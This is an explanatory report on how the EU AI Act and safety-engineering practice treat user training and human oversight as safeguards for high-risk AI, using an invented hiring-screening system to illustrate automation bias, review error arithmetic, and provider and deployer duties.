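# User training and assumed expertise as safeguards for high-risk AI systems

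## How a user's knowledge comes to count as a safeguard

Rules for high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) treat a system's users as part of what keeps it safe. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants cannot prevent every misjudgment, but it can tell its customers where the software tends to fail, and they can train their staff to notice and correct those failures. Regulators count this knowledge among the measures that keep the risk acceptable, along with the product's own features. The idea comes from safety engineering, and medical device makers have used it for much longer than AI developers.

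The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. High-risk systems face the strictest rules short of a ban because they are part of a regulated product or serve a listed purpose such as hiring or policing.

### One system and the people around it

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe an invented but realistic hiring system. Applicants record videos of themselves answering interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and a second, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each transcript from 0 to 100 percent fit. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, but may ignore them. The system is known to produce poor transcripts when the sound is poor, especially if the applicant's first language is not English, and a poor transcript can lower a suitable applicant's score.

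The firm that develops this system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The hiring manager is the overseer, whose job is to monitor the output and to correct, reject or stop it. Gaube and colleagues also add a technician and a compliance officer as backup for the manager. The technician watches performance across groups of applicants and the compliance officer handles reported problems, so a single applicant with a bad microphone depends on the manager.

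Before selling the system, the provider has to state its intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions the provider has in mind. Here that might be first-round screening of interviews in English, with adequate sound. The provider includes this in the instructions for use, along with the system's limits. Even if the provider has also improved the transcription and added a tool that warns of bad audio, some applicants will still get a wrong score. The risk that remains after all such measures is the residual risk. Human oversight, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, is supposed to reduce it further.

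### Why training comes last

Safety engineers rank the ways to reduce a risk and put the user's knowledge last. The best-known version of this ranking, called the risk control hierarchy, is in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an explanation from the British standards body's information service, goes through the ranking in order.

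1. The manufacturer first tries to make the hazardous situation impossible by design. A syringe that nobody can use twice cannot spread an infection through reuse.
2. Where that cannot be done, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as covers, barriers and alarms, which make harm less likely or less severe.
3. If the risk is still too high, the manufacturer gives users information for safety: warnings, instructions and training.

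The manufacturer then estimates the residual risk again. If it is still unacceptable and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer can only modify the device, restrict its intended use or abandon the project.

In the hiring system, the first step could be to ask applicants to type their answers, which would eliminate transcription errors. The second could be a block that withholds the score whenever the sound quality falls below a set level. The third is to instruct managers, through a paragraph in the manual and an hour of training, to listen to the recording themselves when the sound is bad. All three address the same hazard, but the block works for every recording, even when the manager is tired, while the training works only if the manager remembers it, recognises that it applies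 to this recording, and makes the effort to listen.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives much the same reasons. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) ranks labelling and training below design because users have to remember the information or look it up, the label may not be at hand during use, and knowledge from training decays. The FDA issued a revised edition in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the revision changed definitions, documentation and an appendix but left the central framework intact.

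Training comes last in the order, but the FDA still advises manufacturers to address a hazard in the labelling and any training unless a design change removes the possibility of a mistake completely. Training therefore appears in nearly every safety case. It becomes a problem when manufacturers rely on it for protection that the first two steps should have provided. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes such a case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, sometimes proposed unsafe or incorrect ones. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

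The hierarchy also fits AI awkwardly in one respect. The FDA's examples of safe design include automating a function that people tend to get wrong by hand. That is sound advice for an infusion pump, but with AI the automated function is itself the source of the errors, and the person who used to do the task ends up supervising it.

### Operating the system, detecting its errors, acting on them

"Competent user" can mean three different things, and rules on training often run them together.

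The simplest kind of user knowledge is skill in operating the system. A hiring manager with this skill can load a job description, read the scores and export a shortlist. In Gaube and colleagues' example, the manager's training on the AI system covers skills of this kind, such as how to interpret the suitability score. A vendor can teach these skills in an afternoon and test them with a quiz.

Detecting errors is harder. Gaube and colleagues say the overseer must have the relevant information, notice the cue that points to an error, and interpret that cue correctly. Training can help with noticing and interpreting, but it cannot supply missing information. A manager who sees a score of 31 percent but has no access to the recording cannot find the garbled transcript, however well trained. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another difficulty in 1983, which the EDPS also takes up.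 An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only whether the machine's decisions look acceptable, and cannot verify in real time that it follows its rules correctly.

The third meaning is hardly competence, since it concerns whether the workplace gives the overseer the time, authority and manageable workload needed to act. If each recording lasts 20 minutes, listening to 1,000 of them takes 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. A deployer that bought the software to save that time will not spend it on review.

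Two cases in the EDPS paper show how working conditions can defeat oversight. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could formally override it, but they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Better training would have fixed only one of these problems. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, performance targets were a bigger problem than training. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the automated debt notices, but the targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without proper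 review.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar position from theory. In the EDPS's summary, they set four conditions for effective oversight: the system provides a means to intervene, and the overseer has access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Training can help an overseer understand the information, but it cannot add a stop button to a system that lacks one, and it has limited influence on the intentions of a manager whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly.

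### Automation bias and complacency

Even an overseer with time, authority and a good grasp of the job may show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output too readily and to discount evidence against it. This bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the overseer acts on a wrong output. For example, the manager listens to a fluent, well-informed answer, sees a score of 31 percent beside it, and rejects the applicant. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a technical term has come out as nonsense in the transcript, but the manager doesn't check because the audio warning was not triggered.

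Complacency is insufficient monitoring. The complacent manager has stopped opening the recordings, usually after a long run of scores that seemed fine. Complacency often leads to errors of omission, since a person who no longer looks will find only what the system points out, so writers on the subject sometimes use one term for both. The EDPS, for instance, draws on a 2017 paper by Cummings about aviation and other time-critical work, and describes automation bias as a tendency to disregard contradictory information or not to search for it. This description combines a matter of judgement, disregarding what one has already found, with a matter of attention, not searching.

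The distinction matters when designing training, because more time for listening would help the complacent manager but not the one who heard the good answer and deferred to the score anyway. Complacency also has causes other than laziness. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance.

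### The arithmetic of review

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, call oversight effective when it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. In the simplest case, where the risk is a wrong decision and all wrong decisions count equally, three numbers are enough to check whether oversight is effective.

Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let d be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects. Let f be the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. After review, two kinds of error remain: wrong outputs that the overseer missed and correct outputs that the overseer spoiled. The error rate is then

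e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate would have been e. Review therefore helps only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)f, which means the overseer corrects more errors than they introduce.

Suppose the hiring system scores 1,000 applicants and gets 50 of them wrong, so that e is 5 percent. A manager with a catch rate of 60 percent corrects 30 of the 50 and misses 20. If the same manager wrongly overrides 2 percent of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 19 errors, for a total of 39, which is fewer than the original 50. At a false override rate of 4 percent, the manager adds 38 errors, for a total of 58, which is more than without review. Because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the false override rate.

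The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a manager's review to reduce the number of errors. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the share of wrong outputs the manager catches has to be more than 99 times the share of correct outputs the manager spoils. A manager who catches 60 percent of the wrong outputs and spoils 2 percent of the correct ones leaves about 24 errors where there were 10.

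Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, bears directly on what training should teach because it separates two things that a catch rate combines. The first is sensitivity, here the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The second is the criterion, here the amount of evidence a person wants before overriding the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to decisions that people make with AI assistance. It criticizes current research for usually measuring accuracy and agreement with the AI, which do not show whether a design has shifted the criterion.

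Training that only makes people more suspicious shifts the criterion. The manager overrides on weaker evidence and catches more wrong outputs, but also overrides more correct ones. The textbook version of the theory assumes that the evidence of error varies along two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. Under that assumption, suppose a manager starts with a catch rate of 60 percent and a false override rate of 2 percent. If the manager's sensitivity stays the same, the catch rate can reach 80 percent only if the false override rate rises to about 7 percent.

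| Overseer, for 1,000 outputs of which 50 are wrong | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Before training | 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 80% | about 7% | 10 | about 68 | about 78 |
| After training that improves discrimination | 80% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 29 |

An employer who tested the suspicious manager only on wrong outputs would see the catch rate rise from 60 to 80 percent and conclude that the course had worked, even though the total number of errors had doubled. In this model, a manager with the original sensitivity does best by being less suspicious than before, catching only about 45 percent of the wrong outputs and spoiling under 1 percent of the correct ones, which leaves some 35 errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people who take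 advice from an AI, reports a compatible result. A general leaning towards acceptance improves performance where the AI is more accurate than the person, but can harm it where the person is more accurate.

The formula assumes that overriding a wrong output always corrects it. This is true of a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to invite someone to an interview, but less so when the overseer must choose among several alternatives. The formula also gives every error the same weight. If a needless override leads to one extra interview, while a missed error shuts out a qualified applicant because of an accent, then a manager who adds 38 errors of the first kind to remove 30 of the second may be doing a good job. To judge that, someone has to state how much each kind of error counts, and few people would weigh them equally.

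The formula uses a single value of e, so it doesn't allow for errors that cluster. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong scores fall among the 100 applicants with poor sound. The manager who catches 60 percent of wrong scores and spoils 4 percent of correct ones made matters worse by reviewing everybody, which left 58 wrong scores. If the same manager reviews only the 100 applicants with poor sound, 12 of their wrong scores remain, the manager adds about 3 new errors, and the 20 wrong scores among the other applicants stand, for a total of about 35. The review also takes 33 hours instead of 333. To get this result, the manager doesn't have to be more perceptive or more suspicious, but does have to know that the system makes more errors when the sound is poor.

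## The EU AI Act: what it expects users to know and who must train them

The provider is the one most likely to have learned through testing that the hiring system's scores get worse when the sound is poor, but the manager who needs to know this works for the employer. The AI Act therefore gives duties to both. The provider must reduce the risk by design, describe the limits that remain, and build the system so that a person can oversee it. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to someone competent.

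These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and leaving the final decision to a human does not take a vendor's product out of that class.

### Human review does not change the classification

In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this depends on the system's intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, with specific uses under each. A system intended for one of those uses is high-risk no matter how large a role humans play. Filtering job applications and evaluating candidates are on the list, so the hiring system is high-risk even if the manager reads every transcript and makes every decision. Otherwise, a provider could escape the duty to make human oversight work by promising that a human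 would oversee the system.

A system may still be high-risk if its terms and conditions forbid high-risk uses but its marketing encourages them.

Article 6(3) of the Act does contain exemptions. A provider can claim one for a listed system that only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete,
- detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it, or
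- prepares the ground for an assessment.

Providers decide whether they qualify for an exemption. They must document the assessment, and authorities may ask to see it. The draft guidelines call for a narrow interpretation of all four exemptions. Even so, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a gap in the exemption for tools that check past decisions. For example, software might compare a manager's finished shortlist with earlier ones and flag unusual choices. Formally, it only supports the manager, but a manager who trusts it too much will change the shortlist whenever it flags a choice. If the provider has claimed the exemption, the Act's safeguard against such excessive trust does not apply.

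The guidelines are not binding, even on the subject they cover. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, though Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow the Commission.

### From the provider's design to the person at the screen

The chain begins with risk management, under the European Commission's *Article 9*, part of an online edition that includes the amendments of July 2026. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. It then has to choose measures that bring the residual risk to an acceptable level, both for each hazard and overall. Article 9(5) lists these measures in the same order as the risk control hierarchy:

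1. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate.
3. It gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, "where appropriate", training.

Providers must therefore always supply information, but whether they must also offer training depends on the circumstances, and Article 9 contains no test for when training is appropriate. A provider that believes a good manual is enough can leave training out, as long as it can defend its judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. Any training it does offer goes to the deployer, here the employer, and whether the employer passes it on to the manager is a separate matter.

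The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to be correct, complete and comprehensible to deployers. The hiring system's provider has to state how accurate the scores are and what is known to affect that accuracy, such as poor sound. It also has to explain how to interpret a score and describe the oversight measures. It need report performance for particular groups, such as applicants whose first language is not English, only "when appropriate". But it must always disclose any known or foreseeable circumstance that may put fundamental rights at risk, so if it knows that accents and bad microphones together produce unfair scores, it has to tell its customers.

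A manual is not enough for oversight, however. The European Commission's *Article 14* is about the product itself, which the provider must design so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
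- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A screen that plays the recording beside the score is a measure of the built-in kind, and an instruction to listen whenever the audio warning appears is one for the employer. (For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) adds a check by two people, with exceptions.)

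The five abilities cover operating the system and detecting its errors quite well, but they cover acting on those errors only in the technical sense. An override button is useless to a manager whose boss has forbidden overrides, and the system's provider cannot lift that ban.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers that deploy a high-risk system to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use it according to its instructions. They must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A heavy workload, like that of the Polish employment advisers, may breach this duty, depending on what "support" means. The article doesn't define the word or set a minimum time per case. It also lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight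 measures, and an employer could cite that to defend thin staffing.

Some of the employer's other duties as deployer depend on a capable overseer. The employer must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that even correct use creates a serious risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The provider must feed data from actual use back into its risk management. If the overseer does not recognise a garbled transcript, the employer may have nothing to report, and the provider may keep believing that its audio warning works.

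### How much expertise may a provider assume?

The last sentence of Article 9(5) requires providers, when they reduce the risks of use, to give "due consideration" to the technical knowledge, experience, education and training "to be expected by the deployer", and to the "presumable context" of use. The phrase "expected by the deployer" makes more sense as the training that one can expect a deployer to have, though it could also mean the training that a deployer expects to get.

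One can read the sentence as permission to rely on that expertise. A provider that sells only to large companies with professional recruiters could then assume that users know how to judge an interview answer, and count this among the reasons why the residual risk is acceptable. The words "expected" and "presumable" support this reading, because a provider cannot inspect every customer and has to work from a forecast. Article 9(3) also supports it by limiting the provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information, none of which can change a recruiter's caseload. Because Article 26(2) obliges employers to appoint trained people, a provider can also argue that it may plan on their doing so. Laux and Ruschemeier's list of the causes of automation bias gives this reading some support, since it includes tiredness, workload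 and social environment, which a provider cannot control.

One can also read it as an obligation to design for users who know little. If most customers are small firms where an office manager hires someone twice a year, the provider can expect little expertise and has to make up for the gap in the product. The sentence opens with the aim of "eliminating or reducing risks", which fits badly with lowering safety standards because users are presumably experts. The order of measures also supports this reading, since design comes first, as far as technically feasible, and Article 9(5) has no exception for expert customers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, one has to judge a provider's measures by whether they work, and a provider cannot discharge its duty just by supplying information.

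Writing "for trained recruiters only" in the manual would have some legal effect, but the provider would still have to consider untrained users. Under the Act's definitions, which appear in the comparison of the old and new texts in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the intended purpose covers the conditions of use that the provider specifies. Use by an untrained person would then fall outside the intended purpose and count as misuse. The provider must still evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that an employer might skip the training.

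It is less clear what the provider must do after evaluating the misuse. Article 9(2) ties risk management measures to risks that arise when people use the system as intended, which would exclude the untrained recruiter. But Article 9(5) calls for design measures against all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, and these would include the recruiter's misuse. The inconsistency seems to come from loose drafting rather than a deliberate distinction.

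On balance, the text favours the stricter reading, but it leaves room for a provider to rely on expertise that it has good grounds to predict. A maker of radiology software, for example, can reasonably expect its users to be radiologists. But if a provider advertises its hiring software with "no training needed", it cannot expect trained recruiters, even if the manual specifies them, because promotional material also counts towards the intended purpose. In cases between these two, the requirement of "due consideration" is weak. The provider must think about its users, and because Article 9 also requires documentation, an authority could ask how it predicted their expertise. However, the article does not require a survey of customers or a trial with typical users. Courts have not had to choose between the readings because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

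### Who is responsible for an untrained recruiter?

Suppose the high-risk duties already apply, and the employer gave its recruiter a login and nothing else. A qualified applicant's bad microphone garbled the transcript, the applicant scored 31 percent, and the recruiter sent a rejection.

The employer has breached Article 26(2), because it assigned oversight to someone without the necessary training. It makes no difference that the provider offered no course, since the employer's duty does not depend on one. If the instructions told users to listen to the recording when the sound is poor and the employer had made no arrangements for this, it has probably breached Article 26(1) as well. The employer cannot pass the breach on to the recruiter, because Article 26 puts no duty on the employee at the screen. (A recruiter who works alone and uses the system professionally is a deployer, and would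 have to see to their own training.)

The provider may also be fined, and the employer's failure does not excuse it. If testing showed the problem with poor sound and the instructions did not mention it, the provider breached Article 13. If the provider could have blocked scores for inaudible recordings but relied on a warning in the manual, it may have breached Article 9(5) by using information in place of design. In both cases, a trained recruiter might have made the same mistake. The case against the provider is weak if it built the best audio check available, described what the check misses and offered training that the employer declined.

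The hard case lies between these. The provider did everything on paper, but it knows from its own usage data that most of its customers never train anyone. If a provider may rely on employers to meet their legal duty, only the employer is at fault, but if it must design for the users it actually has, it has to change the product. The stricter reading is again more convincing, because Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring after sale, so a provider that knows recruiters are untrained can no longer presume otherwise.

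### AI literacy before and after July 2026

Article 4 of the Act also sets a general duty to provide training in AI literacy. This duty covers all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their opportunities, risks and possible harms. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the duty on 27 July 2026.

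Under the old text, providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who used AI on their behalf. Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". A new sentence adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Under both versions, organisations must consider people's existing knowledge and training, the context of use, and the people the system will be used on.

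The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have gone further and replaced the mandatory duty altogether, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reported. The stated purpose of the Omnibus was simplification. Before proposing it, the Commission had asked companies about their difficulties with the Act, including through a public consultation and a panel of small and medium-sized enterprises. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, had to agree on the final text. They kept a duty on companies but removed the "sufficient level", and they gave the Commission and the member states the task of helping companies meet the duty. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance.

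One argument for keeping some duty is that literacy indirectly protects the people whom AI affects by helping to make the Act's other rules work, as the European Commission explained in its earlier questions and answers on Article 4. The argument for flexibility is that organisations differ too much for a single standard. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that there is no one-size-fits-all solution. The burden argument is persuasive for a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot, but much less so for an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants.

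In practice the change may be smaller than the wording suggests. Even under the old text, the Commission held that employers did not have to measure what their employees knew. A company could document its training with a list of courses and participants, and it still can. The main difference is that it no longer risks an authority judging its courses insufficient.

The Bundesnetzagentur's advice shows that a company can comply with Article 4 and still leave a hiring manager unprepared. It requires no certificate, standard course or AI officer, though it recommends that companies keep records, evaluate their measures and run refresher courses. It suggests three stages of training: the basics of data and AI, the technology and risks of the systems the organisation uses, and the needs of particular roles. A manager might not learn that poor sound lowers scores until the second or third stage.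 The regulator describes these stages as neither binding nor exhaustive, so a company could stop after a general introduction and argue that it had supported the development of AI literacy.

This is why Article 26(2) still matters. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the Omnibus left in place the more specific competence and training requirements for high-risk systems.

| | Article 4, old text | Article 4, new text | Article 26(2) |
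|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | All AI systems | All AI systems | High-risk systems |
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers | Deployers |
| Whose knowledge | Staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf | The same | People assigned to oversight |
| Standard | Measures to ensure a sufficient level, to the best extent | Measures to support development, no guaranteed individual level | The necessary competence, training, authority and support |
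| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 requires employers to make an effort to train staff, while Article 26(2) requires the person overseeing the system to be competent. If a manager takes a course and learns nothing, the employer has arguably satisfied Article 4 but has still put someone without the necessary competence in charge. Article 26(2) also requires that person to have authority and support, which no literacy course can provide. Organisations may find this hard to document. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether they know about the sound problem or have time to listen.

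### Fines and start dates

According to *Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's reference copy of the Act's penalty rules, companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the provider duties in Article 16 or the deployer duties in Article 26. Article 16 requires providers to meet the rules on risk management (Article 9), instructions (Article 13) and oversight design (Article 14), so a provider can be fined for breaching any of these. An employer can be fined under Article 26 for using an untrained overseer.

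Neither Article 16 nor Article 26 contains the literacy duty, but Article 4 still creates legal risk. The law firm CMS warned in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, which covers the old version of Article 4, of enforcement by regulators and private lawsuits by people affected. The Bundesnetzagentur still holds that a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. A rejected applicant's lawyer might therefore be able to use Article 4 in court even if no authority enforces it.

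The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Annex III areas, including the hiring system, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Until 2 December 2027, Article 4 is the Act's only training duty for an employer that uses the hiring system.

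Some systems may be exempt for longer, because the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if their design later changes significantly (EdLaw, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. An employer that buys hiring software in early 2027 and never receives a redesigned version might never come under Article 26(2). Hiring software changes often, so few employers are likely to remain exempt permanently, but the rule gives providers a reason to describe their updates as minor.

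### Can anyone prove that an overseer was aware?

Article 14's list of abilities includes awareness of automation bias, which is unusual for a product safety law. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other, although overseers are also prone to biases such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. The Commission included automation bias in its first draft in 2021 with little explanation. An opinion of the European Parliament gave a fuller one, which referred to experiments and called for safety by design and for oversight based on appropriate training. The final recitals, which set out the Act's reasons, do not include that explanation.

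Laux and Ruschemeier first object that Article 14 places the duty only on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. Psychologists also trace automation bias to fatigue, workload, task complexity, accountability and training, which are largely up to the employer. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that "necessary" training includes training on automation bias and employers share the duty as far as they control the causes. They call this interpretation plausible, and it is hard to see what an overseer's necessary training would be if it left out automation bias. But Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and an employer facing a fine would cite that omission in its defence.

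Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as a notice requirement. A provider could add a paragraph to the manual, or a line on the screen, saying that people tend to trust computers too much. A manager using the system would then know about automation bias but might not act any differently. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act should aim to reduce the bias, and they note that some effective measures, such as a lighter workload, don't raise awareness.

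Encouraging users too strongly to disagree with a system can also do harm. The Act names only overreliance as an error, so providers may design their systems to encourage disagreement. Laux and Ruschemeier think this may be a deliberate choice to accept human mistakes so that machines do not end up deciding. Those mistakes would harm the employer and the applicants. With an accurate system, such a design can easily add more errors than it removes, as happened with the manager whose training only added suspicion.

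The main difficulty is proving whether the manager was aware of automation bias. Courts often establish states of mind, such as whether a killing was intentional, but probably nobody asked the manager about automation bias on the day of the rejection. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, the provider is responsible for whether awareness arises, not only for enabling it. They suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence that the provider or the employer failed in its duty.

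But then someone has to show that it occurred, and a single decision is rarely enough evidence. The manager who rejected the applicant with a score of 31 percent may have deferred to the number, or may have thought the answers were weak. Researchers distinguish between these explanations by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, but recreating a workplace for such an experiment after the event would usually cost too much. Standardised tests of susceptibility might help one day. The paper is cautious about them because psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

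The remaining option is expert witnesses, who can examine what the overseer was told and how the oversight worked in practice. They could use the time stamps in the system's logs, and deployers must keep the logs that are under their control for at least six months. If the recordings last 20 minutes and the manager decided each case in ten seconds, the manager did not listen to them, which proves insufficient monitoring. But the time stamps would not expose a manager who listened to the whole interview, thought it was good, and followed the low score anyway, because they would show that the manager spent enough time on the case.

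Bias is also hard to prove when nobody agrees on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider treats a hiring system as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The rates are 30 and 40 percent, a ratio of 75 percent, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. An overseer might reasonably disagree, because inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage either and has relied more on context and judicial intuition. If the overseer accepts the shortlist, it is unclear whether that was an error, let alone a biased one.

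The argument is strongest for disputes of this kind. Anyone can check the garbled transcript for errors by comparing it with the recording. An employer could add a few recordings with known transcription errors to the manager's queue, then count how many errors the manager catches and how many correct scores the manager changes. Showing a breach of Article 26(2) also does not always require proof of bias. An inspector can use schedules, emails and interviews to establish whether the employer trained the manager, allowed overrides and left time for listening. The employer's duty may therefore be easier to enforce than the provider's, although the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duty.

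An employer that meets both duties may still face restrictions under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even where a person had the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even if the provider and the deployer have both complied with the AI Act and the overseer knows about automation bias. A hiring decision could therefore count as automated even if a well-trained manager makes it, if that manager nearly always follows the score.

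Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will spell out the AI Act's requirements to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it. The most demanding version would test each oversight arrangement by experiment. They doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose that expense on every high-risk system, and suggest a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, as a cheaper alternative.

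## The draft European standards: how a provider would show that oversight works

The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not specify how many errors an overseer has to catch, or how a provider could prove that overseers catch them. Technical standards are supposed to fill in these details, but the two that matter most for training are still drafts.

### What a harmonised standard does for a provider

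A harmonised standard turns the general requirements of an EU law into specific ones. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards institutes. Following the standard is voluntary, but providers that do so gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that their system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers that don't follow it must demonstrate for themselves that their system meets those requirements.

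The presumption begins only once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission submits a published standard for citation only after reviewing whether it reflects the Act accurately. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, the first AI Act standard, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the procedures by which a provider organises its work. A provider that follows it may have an excellent procedure for testing oversight and still not know whether hiring managers notice a garbled transcript.

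The standards would help employers less than they would help providers. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the provider's duties on risk management, instructions and oversight design. The employer's duty to appoint trained overseers is in Article 26, so even a finished standard would not create a presumption that a particular manager's training is good enough.

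### The risk management draft sets no pass mark

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, draft of May 2026) covers the provider's risk management. Standards bodies sell the full text. The free sample contains only the introduction, the scope, some of the definitions and the titles of the other clauses.

Clause 9.1 is titled "Hierarchy of risk control", and the clauses after it are about verifying the measures and evaluating residual risk. Article 9 has no test for when a provider must offer training, and it is unclear from the titles whether the draft contains one. Clause 4.3, "Competence of personnel", is among the requirements for the provider's own risk management system, and it is also unclear from the title whether "personnel" includes a customer's overseers.

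Under the draft's scope, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. One provider of hiring software might decide that oversight is adequate when managers catch 60 percent of wrong scores, while a competitor might insist on 90. This freedom is reasonable, because a single figure for both hiring software and tumour detection would make no sense. But it also lets a provider choose a criterion its product already meets, and an authority that objects cannot cite a number in the standard.

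Some of the draft's definitions also bear on training. Reasonably foreseeable misuse can be unintentional and includes the behaviour of all relevant types of users, which fits an untrained recruiter who misreads a score. The draft lists a user guide as something a provider can test, and a usability study as a possible form of testing in real-world conditions. A provider could therefore include a trial of its manual with real recruiters in its testing, though the definitions do not require this. "State of the art" means generally accepted good practice and does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. Laux and Ruschemeier wanted standards to keep up with research on automation bias, but this definition would let providers wait until findings are generally accepted before acting on them.

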